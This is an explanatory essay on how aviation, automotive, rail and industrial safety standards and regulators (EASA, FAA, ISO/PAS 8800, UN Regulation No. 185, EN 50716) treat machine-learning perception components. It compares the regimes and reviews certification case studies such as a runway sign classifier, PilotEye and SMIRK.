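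NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second proposal will connect it to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Until then, a company developing a runway detector will know what kind of evidence EASA wants, but not exactly how it fits into aircraft certification. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026. In September 2026, AVweb reported that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. For now, EASA handles early applications individually, using special conditions based on the concept papers.

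EASA (2026) opened its proposed Issue 03 for comment from June to August. It covers what might follow those rules, adding Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan. Approvals may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals above Level 1 before 2035.

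### How the EU AI Act applies to aircraft

EASA wrote its proposal partly because of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, a category that can include safety components of products. These requirements include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

As Mondaq (2026) explains, the Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to some regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, but for aircraft, cars and trains it relies mainly on each industry's existing laws to incorporate them. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation for this purpose, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to the high-risk requirements. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore probably meet these requirements mostly by following EASA's rules.

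In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept the arrangement for aircraft but postponed the obligations for AI safety components in products until 2 August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A function that only assists users or improves performance is no longer automatically high-risk if its failure does not endanger health or safety.

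Under the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, detecting harmful situations is a safety function, but optimising efficiency is not. A detector that warns pilots about No Entry signs would therefore probably be a safety component, even though the pilots also look for the signs. Software that suggests a fuel-saving altitude probably would not be, if a bad suggestion could do no harm.

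### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models. These regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and manufacturers to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level, but they do not specify how to develop the equipment. The FAA has given a lower priority to models that keep learning in service, which may need new regulations.

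For now, the FAA and each applicant agree on the necessary evidence in an issue paper, which records how a particular project will deal with a novel problem. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have done this for a level D cruise-altitude adviser. When several issue papers lead to similar answers, the FAA plans to combine them into position papers for common uses of AI, and eventually into advisory circulars like those it has for ordinary software.

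The FAA's roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft memo for late 2024 and the first position papers for early 2026, but gave no date for the circulars. The agency's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies open for comment on 28 September 2026. Congress may put some pressure on the process. AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* describes a bill that would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan covering its issue papers, its use of industry standards and how it will develop stable policy. The bill is about new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, and has no certification provisions specific to AI.

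The FAA wants developers to start with uses in which a failure would do little harm. It also accepts a lower assurance level for some small drones. A failure that could lead to loss of control would normally call for level A on an airliner, but level D may be appropriate on a small drone. Drone makers could therefore gain experience with learned components in functions that airliner manufacturers could not yet use them for. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen models might be possible in three to five years.

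In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the finished system meets them. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the examples are illustrative.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement or evidence for a sign detector |
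|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Boxes match the labelled signs to within a few pixels |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its ODD | At night, which is outside its ODD, it reports that it is unavailable |
| Expected error | The statistical error in use | It misses the sign in at most 10% of images |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Testers are 99.9% confident that the true miss rate is below 11.2% |
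| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | A little blur does not make a sign disappear |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | There are images at all distances and in all permitted weather |

A tester can measure most of these on the finished model. The definition of behaviour is less satisfactory. It calls outputs inside the ODD "intended" and outputs outside it "unintended", so missing a sign on a clear day because the grass was brown would count as intended behaviour. The requirement on expected error might catch the mistake, but only if the test images included enough brown grass. The FAA's list also doesn't replace DO-178C's search for functions that can't be traced to a requirement.

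### What the regulators disagree about

Both regulators have helped write ED-324, but neither is fully satisfied with it. The FAA objects that it focuses too much on how people develop a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. This view has some support, since EUROCAE itself called the document a "Process Standard" when it announced the 2025 consultation.

The two sides also use "learning assurance" differently. For EASA and the committee, it covers everything from the data to evidence that the model generalises. Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on AI, uses it much more narrowly in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025). Pham assigns learning assurance to the people who write the training software, and makes others responsible for the model's behaviour, the final software and the safety of the aircraft. If learning assurance means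 only that the training software works properly, the FAA's reluctance to base a standard on it is understandable.

In practice the two approaches overlap a good deal. ED-324 requires developers to test the trained model and then the finished component, so a team with excellent records but a poor detector should fail. EASA's guidance on training software shows that it also prefers developers to concentrate on the frozen model. The FAA wants evidence that the data are complete, which testers cannot get from the finished model alone.

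The disagreement would matter more for a model whose training data is unknown. Suppose a company buys a network that another firm trained on millions of internet pictures without keeping a list of them. The company tests the network on 15,000 independent encounters with signs, and it never fails. The company would still have trouble with ED-324's data management, because it could not check the original training data or trace the model back to them. Under the FAA's approach, the company would have good evidence of a low expected error, but would still have to deal with data completeness. This problem is realistic because many modern vision systems start from networks trained on large general collections of pictures.

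EASA's concerns about ED-324 are more practical. It needs the standard in time to support its rules, which have to respond to the AI Act. The postponement to August 2028 probably makes this easier, but ED-324's target date has also moved, from June to December 2026. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic control as well as aircraft, to include the whole process from requirements to integration, and to draw on many projects.

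Both regulators accept DO-178C, so software developers can use largely the same evidence in Europe and the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, hope ED-324 will make this possible for learned components too. If it doesn't, they warn, companies may have to certify the same component twice, at a cost that could keep them from using machine learning at all. They recommend that the regulators run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU aviation safety agreement. Until then, they advise companies to build modular learned components that can satisfy whichever regulator is stricter.

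## What do the standards for cars, trains and industry require?

The car industry has divided the problem between three documents, whereas aviation is putting its rules for learned components into a single new standard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 applies both to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. One requirement from the crossing example of Gauerhof and colleagues shows how the three fit together. From 50 metres away, the detector must find pedestrians on or close to the crossing, missing each one in at most one frame in five.

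### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

The detector may miss people it would otherwise have found if a memory fault changes some of its weights, or if a programmer's mistake shrinks the camera images too much. These are malfunctions, so the ISO 26262 chain of safety goals and requirements applies to them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft from the next edition, excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

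ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It applies when nothing is broken but, for example, the detector misses a pedestrian because the sun is low behind her. In the standard's terms, the detector's weakness is a functional insufficiency and the low sun is a triggering condition. The insufficiency can also be in the specification, for example if nobody required the detector to work at sunset.

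ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The detector finds a woman on the crossing in daylight | The detector misses her in low sun |
| Unknown | Nobody thought of a man in a bear costume, but the detector finds him | Nobody thought of a man carrying a mattress, and the detector misses him |

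For a known hazardous scenario, such as a pedestrian in low sun, engineers estimate how often it occurs and how severe the harm could be. They can then improve the detector, add a radar, or switch off automated driving in strong glare. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they drive long distances, vary conditions at random in simulators and study accidents. Once they have found one, such as the man with the mattress, they can deal with it in the same way as a known scenario.

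Developers cannot show that they have found every hazard, so they set a limit on the remaining risk and decide how much testing would support a claim that the risk is within it. They can estimate how often unseen kinds of hazard will occur using a statistical method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose a team meets 30 kinds of hazardous scene in 10,000 hours of driving, 12 of them only once. If driving conditions stay the same, the team can expect about 12 encounters in the next 10,000 hours with kinds not seen in the first 10,000.

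The boundary between the two standards is less clear for a learned component than for ordinary software. For example, if labellers overlooked most of the children in the training pictures, the detector may miss children. That failure could count as human error in development or as inadequate detector performance. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex of ISO 21448 on machine learning, but the car industry wanted a fuller treatment.

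### Deriving requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and insufficient outputs all in one document, so a team does not have to decide which standard covers the problem of the missing children. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard requires. It applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles, including AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as software that tunes an engine.

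According to ISO, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore supplies principles, and each project has to build its own assurance argument from them.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the main steps with a stop sign detector. The steps are similar to those in AMLAS, which Hawkins also led. Engineers first define the input space, which includes road conditions and image format. They then refine the safety requirements that the rest of the vehicle places on the detector.

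Every refined requirement must trace either upwards to a safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, as the 50-metre requirement does, or to a possible cause of insufficient performance. "Find pedestrians with low sun behind them" would be a requirement of the second kind, and it links the detector to the hazard found under ISO 21448. If the detector meets a requirement in only part of the input space, its developers must tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who may have to restrict where the car can drive itself.

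For the stop signs, the vehicle's engineers start with the number of misses they can accept in 1,000 miles. They work down to three requirements for the detector:

- It must find the sign in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Even a 1% error rate would produce a false stop sign every few seconds, so downstream software has to wait for several detections before braking.

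Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. A detector that draws perfect boxes around 90% of the signs, never finds the rest and has no false alarms would score 0.90. It would pass, although the original requirement was to find the sign in 95% of frames. Hawkins does say that developers must justify the score against all three original requirements. In this case they would need a higher score or a separate limit on misses.

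### Data and measures

ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on data, which sets out a separate cycle of requirements, design, collection, verification and maintenance. Developers must analyse how gaps in the data could make the detector break a safety requirement, and each data requirement must trace to a safety requirement. For the pedestrian detector, the low-sun requirement might lead to a data requirement for 500 training pictures of people with the sun behind them.

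Hawkins's example shows how demanding this can be. The detector must keep its score in all levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels make 1,728 combinations, and one data requirement calls for samples of every viable one. The data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. Another requirement is that the classes be equal in size, which would mean about 1,200 images of stop signs, fewer than one per combination. Some combinations are impossible, and the developers add artificial rain, fog and glare to fill the gaps. They then have to show that artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does.

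The pictures also come from German roads, while the car is for Britain. The developers remove German signs that Britain does not use, which makes the remaining pictures more relevant. It does not supply the British signs that Germany lacks. (A stop sign looks the same in both countries, so the example itself suffers little.)

Next, developers choose measures to reduce the risk. Some change the design, such as rejecting images that are too dark and putting the car into a safe state. Others are part of the development process, such as training many candidate models and choosing the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. Developers must justify their choice of AI technology and argue that the measures are effective together. As in aviation, they must also check for differences between the computers used for training and those in the car.

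Hawkins starts from a model that another team trained for a self-driving truck. This saves a lot of computing but relies on the independent tests to reveal any flaws inherited from that model, as with the bought-in network in the aviation example.

### Testing and the assurance argument

People who did not develop the model collect the data for the final tests. In Hawkins's example, they add images at the extremes of the permitted conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Someone still has to work out how thick a real fog this haze level represents, because the detector is meant to do at least as well in fog as a competent driver.

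ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for evidence that the component has no unintended functions. For this, it refers developers to ISO 26262 methods for choosing tests, such as dividing inputs into classes and testing at the boundaries. These methods provide weaker evidence for a neural network than for code, because nobody can confirm that the network treats similar inputs alike.

The results go into the assurance argument, which connects claims to evidence. For the pedestrian detector it might look like this:

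| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector's requirements are right | In simulation, the car stops in time with a detector that only just meets them |
| The data meet their requirements | Counts of pictures in each condition, and a check of the labels |
| The model meets its requirements | Results on pictures from a separate team, including low sun |
| The remaining misses are acceptable | Tests of the radar, and of the rule that ends automated driving in strong glare |
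| The argument remains true in service | Reports of near misses, and a review after each one |

The last row matters because, under ISO/PAS 8800, developers re-examine the argument regularly. If cars in service keep failing to detect people carrying mattresses, the developers may have to retrain the detector, validate it again and get approval for the new version.

This is a sensible way to organise the work and makes gaps easier to notice, but it does not determine how much evidence is enough. Two competent assessors could read the same five rows and disagree about whether the remaining misses are acceptable.

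### What comes next for cars

A follow-up called ISO/PAS 8800-2 was going to set general requirements, but ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) records that the organisation abandoned the proposal on 16 March 2026. ISO continued the work by registering two projects for full International Standards on 7 October: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. These requirements will apply to any kind of AI, and later parts will add detail for particular methods such as machine learning.

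In June, the same ISO group began two technical reports that may help settle how much evidence is enough. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The 2024 document remains available, though ISO lists it as due for revision. Both new standards are at an early stage, so car makers will probably have to work with the 2024 document for several years.

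The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. A 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026 and will end in early January. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL predicted publication in 2027 and listed AI among the topics to update. The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears.

### The UN rules on automated driving

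ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The United Nations' vehicle forum has written rules for self-driving cars, described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including the EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

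Both apply to systems that do all of the driving in some conditions, even if a person must take over in others. Driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control is outside their scope. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists the main demands:

- The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
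- The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which covers how the company finds and controls risks.
- It must submit a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads.
- It must monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events.

The cars must also record safety-relevant data. Regulators can check whether a simulator is credible, and they may demand demonstrations or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley.

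The rules contain little that a tester could apply directly to the pedestrian detector. They require a car to avoid hitting people, but the manufacturer must choose figures such as 50 metres and one frame in five, and defend them in the safety case. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

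Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The forum voted for it in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) sent the text to member countries on 30 July. They have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation becomes law at the end of that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. Its road safety agency is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027.

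Work on the second phase has already exposed some problems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises from the meeting papers. The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment, and that some assessments have no matching requirement. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding what to do. Such a car may have no separate pedestrian detector to which engineers could apply the 50-metre requirement.

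Countries also differ on how to handle updates. One UN paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would regulate how companies develop and change their models, so that each update wouldn't need re-approval. That would be quicker, but the company's own tests would have to catch any new misses that retraining causes.

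Monitoring in service should catch some of these mistakes. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Because crashes are rare, even this indicator would flag far more normal driving than crashes.

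### Classes and uses in industry

ISO/IEC published a technical report for industrial plant, TR 5469, in 2024 to accompany standards such as IEC 61508. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements. The problems it lists for verification include the lack of a specification in advance, limited test coverage and behaviour that engineers cannot separate into parts. Its most useful contribution is a way of sorting AI by technology and by use.

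Technology falls into three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards, as they might to a short decision tree that people can read. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary evidence. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The class also depends on the task, so the same type of network could be in Class II for checking the position of a metal part and Class III for recognising people anywhere in a busy yard.

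The usage level describes how closely the AI is involved in safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Stops a robot when a camera detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Warns a technician that a safety sensor is wearing out |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with automatic decisions possible (B1) or not (B2) | Helps engineers write or test the safety software |
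| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Moves the robot, and erratic movements trip the light curtain more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Schedules orders on a separate computer |

The combination of class and level matters more than either alone. A Class III network needs no safety evidence of its own at level D, provided the separation is sound, but has no known route to acceptance at level A1. A pedestrian detector that can stop a vehicle is at A1, so its acceptance depends on whether it belongs in Class II or Class III. The report cannot settle that for every case, because it depends on how often the detector is allowed to fail and how varied its surroundings are.

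The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design or check safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. These roughly match levels A, B and C. Engineers will use the document alongside the existing standard for their industry.

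Part 3 of TS 22440, which gives examples, is still a committee draft. Voting and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, 2026). TS 22440 will be a technical specification, so it will have less standing than a full International Standard.

### What rail permits

The railway software standard, EN 50716, has no separate route for learned components. Its tables grade techniques for each SIL, from mandatory to not recommended, and developers who depart from them must justify the decision to an assessor. One of the standards it replaced, EN 50128, marked "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4. That entry concerned programs that use AI to correct faults while running, which is a different task from perception, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI.

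A learned obstacle detector therefore has to meet the same demands as other railway software, including traced requirements and a detailed design. EN 50716 gives more room for iterative development than the older standards did, which suits a team that keeps collecting data and retraining, but it does not help the team trace the model's weights to requirements. In practice, the realistic uses for learned components are probably in functions without a SIL, or in systems where conventional equipment provides the protection.

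Railways have much of this equipment. Signalling keeps trains apart without recognising anything, so a camera is needed mainly to detect people and objects on the track. This is harder for a train than for a car, because a train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared from 100 km/h needs about 550 metres to stop. With the camera assumed earlier for the crossing, an adult at that distance would be about four pixels tall, compared with 47 at 50 metres. A train would need a much longer lens and a detector trained on different pictures.

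### How the sectors compare

| Sector and document | What stands in for the detailed specification | Highest assurance level for a learned component | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: draft ED-324 | Requirements on the component and its data, the frozen model, and test results | Level C | Aviation authorities such as EASA and the FAA |
| Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety requirements, data requirements and an assurance argument | No ceiling, so up to ASIL D | The manufacturer's own or hired assessors |
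| Automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185 | A safety case, with a careful human driver as the standard | Does not use levels | A national approval authority |
| Industry: TR 5469 | Methods chosen to provide the properties the task needs | No fixed SIL, but no known route for Class III in a safety function | Assessors under the industry's own standard, with more independence at higher SILs |
| Rail: EN 50716 | Nothing, as the ordinary rules apply | No special ceiling, but the ordinary rules are very hard to meet | An independent assessor and the railway authority |

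The evidence for a deep network is much the same in the car industry as in aviation, and in both it falls far short of what the highest levels imply. Aviation's committee responded by excluding levels A and B, while the car industry set no ceiling and left the decision to whoever assesses the argument. A ceiling is crude because it would exclude even an exceptionally well-tested component, but it protects the public when an assessor is too easily persuaded.

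The choice of assessor matters particularly for Regulation No. 185, because countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. A manufacturer could take its safety case to the authority it expects to be most lenient and then sell the car in the other countries. Until the requirements and assessments match, two authorities could reasonably demand different evidence for the same pedestrian detector. In October 2026, the UN began a series of workshops where experts compare how they apply the rules.

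## What happened when teams tried to comply?

Only a few teams have published accounts of trying to make a learned component comply with a safety standard. The table compares five projects.

| Project | Task of the learned component | Assurance level | Who could catch a mistake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway sign classifier | Find airport signs in camera images | D, later C | The pilot | Research papers that go through DO-178C's objectives one by one |
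| Cruise-level adviser | Suggest an altitude | D | The pilot | FAA approval of the means of compliance |
| PilotEye and Ailumina Vista | Find other aircraft in camera images | C | The pilot | No certificate announced |
| SMIRK | Find pedestrians for an emergency brake | None, as a research demonstrator | The driver, if the brake does not act | A public safety case for a simulated car |
| safe.trAIn | Find obstacles on railway track | None, as a research project | Nobody in the cab | Proposed methods for a future approval |

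### Reading signs to the pilot, at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues started with the version of their sign reader that only reads signs aloud. They wrote requirements for the whole system, then refined them into requirements on the network. The main ones were:

| System requirement | Requirement on the network |
|---|---|
| Recognise signs less than 75 metres away | Recognise signs 10 to 30 pixels high |
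| Respond within 500 milliseconds | Process each image within 100 milliseconds |
| Detect and read signs with at least 95% precision | Find more than 95% of the signs |
| Work in normal light and clear visibility | The same |

The system is hypothetical and the team chose the system-level figures arbitrarily, but the first row still shows how easily a refinement step can go wrong. The system has to cover signs up to 20 degrees to either side, and the software shrinks each camera image to 128 by 128 pixels. If the image spans 40 degrees horizontally and vertically, one pixel covers about 43 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres, so a sign would have to be more than four metres tall to fill 10 pixels. Airport signs are about a metre tall at most, and would fill 10 pixels only within about 18 metres. A network could therefore fully meet its own requirement and still report signs far too late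 for the system. A sharper image or a narrower view would solve this, provided somebody noticed the problem.

The team tested the network on 150 simulated images and about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. A detection counted as correct if the network identified the right type of sign and its box overlapped the true one by more than half. At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. Reviewing the misses, the team found that some conditions had too few training images and that some of the "true" boxes were misplaced. After corrections, the network detected more than 99% of the signs in the simulated and real images combined.

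Fifty real frames are too few to confirm even the 95% requirement. If the network had found the sign in every frame, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the method, and that labelling enough real images for a full test would have been very expensive.

They also tested robustness using images with poor light or visibility, and images of objects that had text but were not signs. In poor light, the network passed if it found the sign or reported nothing. A network that never reported anything would have scored 100% on the robustness tests, although it would have failed the ordinary ones.

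The paper goes through the 11 level D objectives for developing and verifying software. The team left three objectives out of the trial because it saw nothing specific to machine learning in them. These covered the software's architecture and loading and running the software on the aircraft's computer. The team treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements and reviewed them as it would text. To trace the test images, it put them in folders named after the requirements they tested.

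Two other objectives call for software requirements that comply with the system requirements and trace to them. The team counted both as met automatically, because the network's requirements served as system and software requirements at once. This follows accepted practice for software that engineers build from models. As a result, no objective required anyone to compare the 75 metres with the 10 pixels.

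So the claim that a learned component can meet level D seems right, but level D requires little that would expose a mistake of this kind. As with the Warsaw interlock, the process for the aircraft and its systems should catch the mistake, but the trial did not include that process.

### Two networks and a monitor, at level C

The next version can brake the aircraft, so it needs level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes how the team added a second network and a monitor that compares the two. The system as a whole is at level C, and the team argues that each network then needs only level D.

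This depends on the networks failing independently, so the team made them as different as it could. One person had trained the first network in MATLAB on images from the FlightGear flight simulator. Someone else trained the second, which has a different design, in Python on images from the X-Plane simulator. The requirements also specify different electronic hardware, but the team did not get as far as installing the networks on aircraft computers.

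The data requirements are more detailed than before, listing three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, plus three ranges each for the camera's distance from the sign, its height and its sideways position. The team tagged every image with these conditions, and a tool used the tags to link images to requirements and count the images for each requirement. This is a practical way to trace data in both directions, and it would quickly show if there were no images of snow. It would help less with combinations of conditions. There are 1,296 possible combinations and only 500 images in the first network's data set, so at least 796 combinations have no images.

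The distances are a bigger problem. The data requirements cover signs between 10 and 16 metres away, while the system requirement is still 75 metres. An aircraft at Pai's top taxiing speed needs about 20 metres to brake, so if the networks recognised signs only at the distances in their data, the aircraft would pass the sign before it stopped. Every image could trace to a data requirement without anyone discovering the mistake, because it is in the requirement itself.

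The monitor checks that both networks report the same type of sign and that their boxes overlap enough. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and blocks the output if the result is below 0.32. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score one third, so they pass. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not work out how large an error in a sign's position would make the aircraft brake in the wrong place.

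If only one network finds a sign, the monitor marks the output as invalid, so the error is at least detected. If both miss it, they agree, and the aircraft does not brake. The paper reports that the second network scored 100% on its own test images, but does not report how often both networks missed the same sign, which is the most important figure for the safety argument. In Nagao and Machida's experiment, even the best pair of networks were wrong on the same 7.1% of objects.

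The team analysed 23 further level C objectives. It met 14 directly and covered four by testing the trained models instead of the finished program. It justified the other five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. These five include tracing the model to higher requirements, identifying derived requirements and measuring statement coverage, which are largely the objectives a learned component cannot meet. A second network makes some failures less likely, but it does not reveal any unintended function in the first.

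The team also found no equivalent in EASA's guidance for some of DO-178C's objectives, such as checking that the model's test procedures are correct. They suggested that these might be gaps in the guidance.

### An adviser with a known right answer

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow them. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as a compact neural network that replaces an algorithm needing much more computation. Collins chose a function at level D so that the company and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

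Collins began with a white paper describing the network, its intended use and its operational design domain. The company also explained where the training data came from, how it prepared the data and trained the network, and gave test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper that applies to several FAA standards for aircraft equipment. The network got no concessions for being a small part of a larger program.

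This is the only one of the five projects in which a regulator has formally accepted a method, but it is also the least like perception. The network replaces an algorithm, so engineers should be able to run the algorithm on any flight and compare its answer with the network's. They could generate a million test cases without hand-labeling them. Nobody can do this for airport signs or pedestrians, because no algorithm supplies the right answer.

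The FAA approved a means of compliance, which is different from finding that a particular product complies. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report the network's accuracy or the size of its data set, so outsiders cannot judge how much evidence the FAA considered enough.

### The traffic detector

PilotEye is much more like the detectors in the earlier examples. Its neural network uses three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side, to look for other aircraft, including gliders and drones that do not broadcast their position. It warns the pilot, who decides what to do. Daedalean, EASA's partner in the 2020 study, developed the network, and the American manufacturer Avidyne supplied the computer and display. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December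 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, and intended the detector to meet level C. EASA was to review the evidence at the same time.

Daedalean has also developed a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. According to the aviation news service AIN (2025), the company applied separately to EASA for a certificate and planned to install the system first in helicopters belonging to the Brazilian operator Helisul.

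Daedalean's evidence comes mainly from data. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in an interview in Scerri (2025), *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company divided the world into regions and flew over Europe and the United States to collect images of landscapes from deserts to mountains. It trained the network on some of the data, tested it on a separate set and then froze it. Gouverneur said the cameras kept working with insects or dust on the lens, which is relevant to robustness, but he gave no miss or false-alarm rate.

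If regulators applied the usual level C limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour, showing directly with 95% confidence that a component meets it would take about 300,000 flight hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The regulators must therefore be relying on other evidence as well, but they have not published what they would accept.

The expected date of certification has moved repeatedly. In July 2022, Avidyne told AIN (2022) that it was aiming for 2023. By February 2024, the target was the end of 2024 or early 2025, according to AIN (2024). In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025) gave the end of 2025 for both versions.

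The detector does not appear to have been certified since. *Daedalean PilotEye*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA in October 2025, said that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation. The project had by then passed two of its four audits, and the third was due to begin that summer. In the FAA's usual sequence, the first two audits examine the plans and the development work, and the third examines verification. The project had therefore probably not yet faced the hardest question for a learned component, which is whether its test results are good enough.

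In January 2026 the European defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. The announcement (Destinus, 2026) refers to Daedalean's "certified" technologies in its standard company description but does not report a certificate for either detector. None of the companies or regulators involved seems to have announced one since. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) still described demonstrations of cockpit AI and rules that EASA had yet to write.

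It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to machine learning. New avionics often take longer to certify than their makers hope, and the two regulators were working out their rules during the project. Daedalean's priorities may also have changed. Destinus says work on civil aviation will continue, but it also plans to use the technology in interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur now manages its military programmes.

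### A simulated car and a driverless train

A Swedish team of researchers and companies built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car, to try out AMLAS, the York method for safety cases. When the car's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A further check rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that the car does not brake for an unfamiliar object that the network has misclassified as a pedestrian.

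The team limited the simulated car's operational design domain to a country road in daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The requirements on the network resemble those Gauerhof and colleagues wrote for the crossing, including a limit on missed frames in a short sequence. Because the team could generate as many labelled images as it needed, it could check requirements that Gauerhof's team had to leave untested.

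"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" made public both the software and the whole safety case for its pedestrian emergency braking system, which manufacturers rarely do. This makes SMIRK useful for teaching and for comparing methods. The safety argument applies only to the simulator, though. Anyone who wanted to use SMIRK on a real road would have to show that the network recognises real people, who wear far more varied clothes than the simulated pedestrians, carry things and walk in groups.

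The German project safe.trAIn was more ambitious. From 2022 to 2024, Siemens and its partners studied how to gain approval for driverless regional trains in which a learned component would watch the track for people and obstacles. They looked for ways to fit such a component into the existing railway approval process. One of their methods starts with a list of known weaknesses of learned components, such as unrepresentative data or sensitivity to small changes in an image. For each weakness, developers set a requirement and collect evidence that they have dealt with it.

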